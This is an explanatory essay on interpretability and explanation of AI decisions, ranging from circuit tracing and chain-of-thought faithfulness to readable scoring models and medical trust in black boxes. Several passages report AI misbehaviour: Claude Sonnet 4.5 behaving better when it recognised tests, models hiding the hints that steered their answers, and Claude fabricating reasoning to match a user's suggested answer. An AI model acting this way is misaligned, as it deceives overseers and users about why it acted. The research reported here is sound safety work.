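The graphs copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws information from. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the team's graph shows little more than that features tied to option B led to the answer "B". It leaves out the interesting part, which is how Claude picked out 1945. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature may matter because something else has switched it off. And the substitute model may get the same results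 as Claude by different means. When the team made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words, and a loan file could easily contain thousands. Some researchers try to reduce the labour by training sparse networks, which have far fewer connections to analyse. For existing models, Lindsey and colleagues concede that using their method and finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

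### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published another way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, the same rates of change that saliency maps use. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Roughly, if strengthening a pattern makes the word "Texas" more likely later on, whatever the text is about, the lens labels that pattern "Texas".

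The researchers call the patterns they find this way the J-space, which occupies a band of intermediate layers. They report that a model can name what is in the J-space when asked and can bring a concept into it when instructed. The J-space also carries intermediate reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down, and many different later calculations can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of a person's brain activity that is consciously accessible, such as a plan to go shopping, rather than to the circuits that adjust posture.

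The lens would help anyone who wants to know what a model was about to output but didn't. However, it is designed to find only what the model could put into words, and most of the processing happens outside the J-space. If a lender ran the lens on its chatbot and saw no sign of the applicant's postcode, it couldn't conclude that the postcode had no influence.

The finding is also new, and much of the early discussion concerns consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) assess the finding against the brain theory that inspired it. They wrote after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team was still revising its paper, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is well informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result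 doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Whether it does has no bearing on how useful the lens is for explaining outputs.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

Many researchers in this field originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has dropped that goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of that team, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

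The Google DeepMind team sets out its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, much as Anthropic's substitute network does. It kept reducing the rewriting error but couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered, since some error always remained. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, which was mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

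The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, found the direction in the activations that separated them, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This crude method did better than sparse autoencoders and didn't require a detailed account of the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also argues for tasks that can show whether a method works on today's models.

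One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can predict the use of a major scientific discovery in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. A third thinks the team should never have needed to change course, because the failure of the ambitious programme was foreseeable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability by whether some chosen measure of performance improves.

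The last objection is partly valid when the purpose is explanation. Subtracting a direction from the activations can change what a model does without revealing why it did it, which doesn't help a refused applicant who asks for reasons. But Google DeepMind's approach allows for tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team's experience in 2024 suggests that an explanation that never has to pass such a test could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. The stronger argument for the ambitious programme is that the wrong methods may score well on today's tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

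### Written reasoning and planted hints

Reading a chain of thought requires no special tools, but the text may not match what the network computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing them.

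A chain of thought is more plausibly faithful than an explanation given after the answer, because the model writes it first and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

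Lindsey and colleagues found the same variation inside the network. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps said. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't readily compute, by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this figure by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning on the cosine problem ended at the new answer each time, while the square-root reasoning still ended at the correct one. The graph couldn't show why Claude used the suggestion, since that depended on attention.

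Much larger experiments also plant hints, and they need no access to the network. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches its answer to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In the best-known such experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

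Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and got 10,276 switched answers that he could assess. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning for each relied on the hint. For comparison, he also used a two-stage check that accepted any reasoning containing keywords such as "professor" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

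| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint, by the two-stage check | By the Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
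| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

These rates are mostly well above the earlier ones, but they depend heavily on how they were measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% with Chen and colleagues and 75% or 95% with Young, depending on the measure. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of a mention, and the model may have changed between the tests. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score by one measure and is in the lower half by the other. It would be unwise to quote any of these figures as a model's "faithfulness" without saying how it was measured.

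The differences between kinds of hint are easier to trust, at least when a single judge scores all the responses. In their reasoning, the models acknowledged a hint that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation in 35.5% of cases, compared with 53.9% for the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor and 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorisation. They mentioned flagrant hints fairly often, but were much less likely to mention ordinary social pressure, which users are far more likely to apply unintentionally. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

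Other studies find the same weakness but differ on whether it is shrinking. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that models systematically underreported hints across more than 9,000 test cases. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than those without that training. It suggests that the way these models earn rewards in training may explain the difference, but Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

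### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. For it to be faithful, they say, its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose everything relevant that influenced the answer. The hint experiments show that models often fail the last condition. To show how a model can fail the other two, Barez and colleagues use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model may write that the third side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Its answer is right but can't have come from the written steps.

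Barez and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of recent research papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers the share was 38%, but that is only 16 of 42. They consider chains of thought useful for communication and don't want people to stop reading them. But they want developers to check them against the model's internals, for example by changing activations as in the Dallas case, before anyone relies on them for an important decision.

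In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint experiments wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does many calculations at once, so a summary of a few paragraphs has to leave some out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. They also found that models mention hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget, so lack of room may explain some omissions.

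Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Suppose a chatbot recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's missed payments and her postcode, but its written reasoning mentions only the payments. Everything in that reasoning is true of the calculation, so Zaman and Srivastava could call it faithful but incomplete, whereas Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness. Whichever definition is used, if the postcode was decisive, the applicant isn't told the fact she most needs to know, and the true statement about her payments makes her less likely to look for another cause.

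An incomplete account of a model's reasoning may still be good enough for someone monitoring the model for misconduct. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, make this point in the title of a 2025 post, "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (CoT stands for chain of thought). Young explains that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without mirroring the computation, as long as its contents tend to correlate with the behaviour the monitor is looking for. A plan to cheat that appears in the text is worth acting on even if other plans never appear. On the evidence up to 2026, a chain of thought is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the lack of any mention of an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

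### Who can use these accounts

Tracing circuits requires a model's weights and activations. For a closed model such as Claude, only the company's staff and people they give access to can do it. For open-weight models, the barrier is now mostly skill and time. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for several of these models, and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring the graphs. An engineer at a bank that runs an open-weight model could use these tools, but a loan officer with a queue of applicants couldn't. Ehsan and Riedl go further, arguing that opening up a language model doesn't help lay users at all.

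Ordinary users can read a chain of thought only if the product displays it, and the final answer is a poor substitute. Young searched chains of thought and final answers for words that referred to the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Users can, however, run a small version of the hint experiment themselves. Someone who has told a chatbot what answer she expects can ask again in a new conversation without giving her opinion. She would need to repeat this several times, because chatbots often vary their answers at random. If the answer regularly changes when she leaves her opinion out, her opinion probably influenced the first answer, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

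## Replacing the black box with a model people can read

A post-hoc explanation leaves the lender with two models, the network and an approximation of it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use a single model that people can read. If an explanation always matched what the black box computes, she says, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and a loan officer can't tell which applicants those are.

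The loan example shows what she means. Working back from the average outputs given earlier produces the network's estimate for each type of applicant (D is high debt, T is short job tenure and M is a missed payment):

| Features present | None | D | T | M | D, T | D, M | T, M | D, T, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

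Only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment have estimates above the lender's cut-off of 0.50. A rule that refuses exactly those applicants would make the same decision in all eight cases. As an explanation of the network, the rule is unfaithful because it leaves out job tenure, which raised the refused applicant's estimate from 0.57 to 0.70. But if the lender replaces the network with the rule, the rule becomes an exact account of why the lender refused her. The lender would lose the estimates, which it might want for setting interest rates.

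Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. The statement that the network would have approved this applicant without her missed payment is true, and knowing it doesn't make the network unnecessary. Rudin objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that knowing this change doesn't help someone who has to weigh a fact the model never saw, such as a new job offer. An officer with a points table can see how much each item counts and judge the job offer on the same scale.

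### Scoring tables, rule lists and additive models

Criminologists were writing scoring tables by hand in 1928, and doctors have since produced hundreds. A program called RiskSLIM built a table from data to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Prior arrests add as many as three points, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds one, and release at 40 or older subtracts one.

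| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A person released at 45 with no prior arrests scores −1, a risk of 11.9%. A person released at 20 with none scores 1, a risk of 50%.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits decides the case. The program CORELS learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

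1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Both programs look for the model with the lowest value of

error on the training data + λ × size of the model

where λ is the price of each extra row or rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS accepts another rule only when it corrects at least one prediction in 100. Trying every possible list would take impossibly long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

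A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a constant, and f₁ is the curve for the first feature, x₁. The left side, the log-odds, rises with p and keeps p between 0 and 1. If every curve were a straight line, this would be ordinary logistic regression. Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that straight lines are often too simple. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off.

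To see why an applicant got a high estimate, an officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value for that feature and adds the heights. The model calculates its estimate the same way, so the officer doesn't have to rely on a separate explanation that could be wrong. The main limitation is that a missed payment adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the applicant's debts, unless the modeller adds a term for that pair of features.

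### Why a readable model is often available

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 loan applicants for a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, compares several models on these data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing scores 0.5.

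| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The first four are black boxes. Most of the differences are too small to mean much because each accuracy figure varies by about two percentage points between test samples. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%. The two-layer additive model won one of the prizes, although the organisers hadn't expected a readable model to compete.

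These models are similarly accurate but rely on their inputs to different degrees. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raises the boosted trees' error by 18% but the logistic regression's by 2%. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of different, equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film that shows four conflicting accounts of one murder.

Rudin and her collaborators argue that the Rashomon effect makes readable models likely. They picture every possible model of the data as a point in a space, with similar models close together. They assume that each complex model has a simple one within a short distance, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that gives nearly the same answers. If the good models fill a large region, many separate balls with that distance as their radius fit inside it. Each ball contains a simple model, which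 is also good because it lies in the region. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the argument formally.

The region tends to be large when outcomes depend partly on chance. Two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict default very well, and a complex model easily fits patterns that arose by chance. Chance matters much less in labeling photographs, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

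By this argument, a readable model is likely but not guaranteed, because the assumption about nearby simple models may not hold and a simpler model may still be too complicated to read. The Rashomon effect also means that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. The lender might be able to read exactly why its model refused the applicant, even though another such model would have approved her.

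### COMPAS and the chance of a typing error

COMPAS is a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner is Northpointe, which trades as equivant. In her slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin points out that staff enter 137 factors by hand for each defendant. Suppose 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that all 137 entries are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 137 times, or about 0.25. The chance of at least one error is therefore

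1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75

The company disputes the number of factors. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, says that most of the 137 concern defendants' needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violent crime score uses at most 26 of the 137. The same calculation gives 23% for 26 entries and 6% for six, although the company's guide suggests that some inputs are themselves totals of several answers. So at the assumed error rate, 75% is the chance of an error somewhere on the form, and the chance of a wrong risk score is lower.

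Rudin reports that a prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A defendant scored by the three-rule list could check age, sex and prior offences and redo the whole calculation, but someone still has to do the checking. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker mention an error with a transparent scoring system that led to the release of a person who then committed a murder while on bail.

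Secrecy also makes it hard to establish whether COMPAS is fair. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants, but assumed that the score changes linearly with age, as the company's guide indicates. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that the general score seems to fall by 0.056 a year until about age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. Once they allowed for this, the score didn't necessarily depend on race. The company replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they lack the real formula and most of the questionnaire answers.

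According to Rudin, the COMPAS documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against neural networks. The three-rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data, which also weakens the excuse for secrecy. Rudin, Wang and Coker don't recommend using that list. It predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, including those with no prior offences, but anyone who reads the list can see this and object.

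### What readability costs in accuracy

On the FICO data, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Most other evidence from tabular data suggests the same. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter to a lender with a million customers.

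*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) includes a test on predicting high-ozone days, with 72 features available. A model using one feature reached an AUC of 0.802, and a model using five reached 0.878. The best model in the search came close to the performance of an unrestricted model while using far fewer features.

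Readable models lose more performance on some datasets than on others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where outcomes depend mainly on combinations of several features. The choice of method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The best at predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which are additive models with curves built from many small decision trees. Methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

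Much of the evidence for Rudin's claim comes from her own group, and the claim requires features that are already meaningful, like the number of missed payments. A neural network might find something useful in years of individual card transactions that is missing from a table of 23 summary figures. But people can use readable models to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them.

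Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. The weaker version is easier to defend because it would show how much accuracy a readable model loses in each case, without assuming that the loss is zero.

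Readable models are harder to build for images, because a short list of pixels means nothing to a reader. Rudin's collaborators have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. The network calculates its prediction as a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. They are only partly readable, however, because a neural network still measures the similarity. A person can see that the network matched two throats but not why it rated them as similar. By 2025 Rudin had limited her claim to most noisy problems with tabular data, and she accepted that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks.

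### Language models built to be readable

Making a language model readable involves much larger trade-offs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

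The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they switched off as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar overall ability. The quotation circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention step then uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

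Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model did leave one out, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had pointed out to them is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

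These models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. Changing the quotation signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output as expected, but the results are preliminary.

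*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But interpreting one small circuit took Gao and colleagues roughly a day.

### Readable models can still mislead

In *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Biecek and Samek call the division of models into transparent ones and black boxes false and harmful. They argue that even ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse, and that the linear models and decision trees used in practice often have hundreds or thousands of variables. Rudin also describes a spectrum, from fully transparent models to lightly restricted ones, so the disagreement is partly about labels. But the objection does apply to some of her examples, such as the additive model that won the FICO prize. It has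 ten subscales and a final formula that combines them, and a busy loan officer might well accept the total without reading the rest.

Biecek and Samek also warn that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and free of bias. For example, Rudin, Wang and Coker themselves found that a model using only a defendant's age, and so very easy to read, was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

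People can also mistake a readable model for a description of the world. Breiman complained in 2001 that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles had claimed to prove something from linear models, often without checking whether the models fitted the data. Those models were readable, and the people reading them were experts. The same mistake is easy to make with the FICO data. Scrambling the share of available credit that applicants have used raises the logistic regression's error by 23% but does not change the two-layer additive model's error. An officer could conclude that this share is crucial to predicting default or irrelevant to it, depending on which model they used.

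*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* raises a different objection, that readable models can't adequately represent many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. On that view, a doctor who chooses a less accurate model because people can read it has to show that its readability helps patients enough to make up for the extra errors.

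## The case for leaving the black box closed

A lender that distrusts explanations of its network, and has no readable model that performs as well, can keep the network and leave it unexplained. There are two main arguments for doing so. One is that a system with a good enough record deserves trust whether or not anyone knows how it works. The other is that users rarely need the system's internals explained. The first argument comes mostly from medicine, where doctors already depend on many things they can't explain.

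### Trust in a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) begin with an objection to post-hoc explanation. Suppose a second program explains a skin-cancer network by relating its diagnoses to the size, shape and colour of moles. A doctor who sees the program's output has no good reason to believe that it shows how the network works unless she knows that the program is sound, and the program may be as opaque as the network. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

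This regress stops as soon as someone can check an explanation directly. A loan officer can test a counterfactual by entering the changed application. A readable model avoids the regress because it needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma suspect that building readable models would defeat the purpose of having AI, but Rudin's results on loan data suggest otherwise for that kind of data.

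Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán first developed with a colleague, Formanek, for computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given earlier results that came from an unreliable process by luck)

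The inequality sets no minimum for how reliable a system must be before a hospital uses it on patients, so the argument depends mostly on four indicators of reliability. Durán and Jongsma's example is dose-AI, an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how each indicator might apply to it.

| Indicator | What it involves | Example for dose-AI |
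|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Engineers compare its doses with worked cases, then with patients' results |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether results come from core features of the model or from flaws in it | Engineers vary the model's assumptions slightly and see whether the doses jump |
| History of use | Recording where systems built in similar ways have succeeded and failed | Hospitals report how earlier versions performed |
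| Expert knowledge | Asking specialists to judge the system and its results | Oncologists review the doses and question any that look wrong |

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because doctors usually make difficult decisions by weighing several expert opinions. They also point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so a system's good record at one hospital is not enough to justify trusting it at another.

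It is not entirely clear whether the theory requires transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that trust doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, call their theory a genuine alternative to transparency that doesn't require opening the algorithm. They add that trust comes in degrees and that the list of indicators can grow to include, for example, a measure of the system's own uncertainty. But they don't rank the indicators, so a hospital gets little guidance when the system's test results look excellent but the oncologists are doubtful.

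### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London argues that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. He also thinks that people overvalue explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

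Medical theories, on the other hand, have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive form of breast removal, because they believed taking out as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. London concludes that testing whether something works matters more than explaining why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

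*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone is a reason to build them. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. London's examples also concern theories about disease, whereas a post-hoc explanation is about a model, so a doctor can know exactly how a network reached a diagnosis and still have no theory of the disease.

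Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a feeling of understanding the network when the reasons offered may not be the ones it used. Changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a quite different explanation, and users tend to combine such partial explanations into a misleading story. Babic and colleagues also don't expect explanations to help much in tracing mistakes, because a medical system may have several opaque components and an investigator would have to piece together several approximate accounts.

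They want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users use it, and to rely more on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. A doctor may know nothing about the trial behind a drug she prescribes, but she trusts the drug because she knows the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved it and other experts have examined it.

When Babic and colleagues wrote, most medical AI lacked the kind of trial evidence that supports aspirin. The FDA had cleared most AI devices through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Doctors who use a device cleared without a trial can rely on neither trial results nor an understood mechanism, so they have less reason to trust it than they have to trust aspirin.

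Critics of post-hoc explanation may also ask too much of it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations may not reproduce a network's exact reasoning. They argue that explanations can still help users understand how the system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together (which experiments can test), and help clinicians justify their decisions. Babic and colleagues suggest letting doctors request outputs for altered inputs. The loan counterfactuals came from the same procedure, so even these critics keep something many researchers would call an explanation.

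### When a good record misleads

A record is an average over past cases, and future cases may differ. Suppose the lender's network has been right about 855 of 900 salaried applicants but only 50 of 100 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is about 90%. If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, its accuracy will fall to about 73%. Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to think of doing that.

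Véliz and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that patients from one postcode, where there is a toxic factory, are more likely to have severe cancer. When their scans are doubtful, it diagnoses severe cancer, and it is right to. Five years later the factory has closed and the risk has fallen, but the network still makes the same diagnosis. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. This is hard to discover afterwards because nobody can observe how a removed tumour would have developed. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the four indicators, would reveal the overtreatment.

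A faithful explanation might also have helped, because a local doctor who learned that the postcode had affected the diagnosis could have remembered that the factory was gone. Aspirin doesn't need this kind of monitoring because, as Véliz and colleagues note, its mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Knoks and Raleigh agree that a track record is sometimes enough to justify leaving the black box closed. Standardised scans of a single organ vary little, so a network that has processed thousands of them is unlikely to receive a very unusual one. The risk is higher where inputs vary more, as loan applications in a recession seem to. Robustness analysis is supposed to show how a system performs under new conditions, but Knoks and Raleigh call it a "promissory note" for neural networks because it isn't clear which conditions engineers should vary.

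A model can also be right for reasons that make it dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that made the predictions accurate. Testing on past patients could not have revealed the danger, since those patients had received that care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the asthma term and correct it.

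Defenders of closed systems can reply that the model's accuracy in predicting deaths did not show that it should be used to decide whom to send home. A trial of that decision would have exposed the problem. But inspecting the model exposed it without putting patients at risk, so the example supports using both methods. Similarly, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis model that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow rather than signs of the disease. Such a model could perform well in its own hospital but badly in one where staff order tests in a different sequence.

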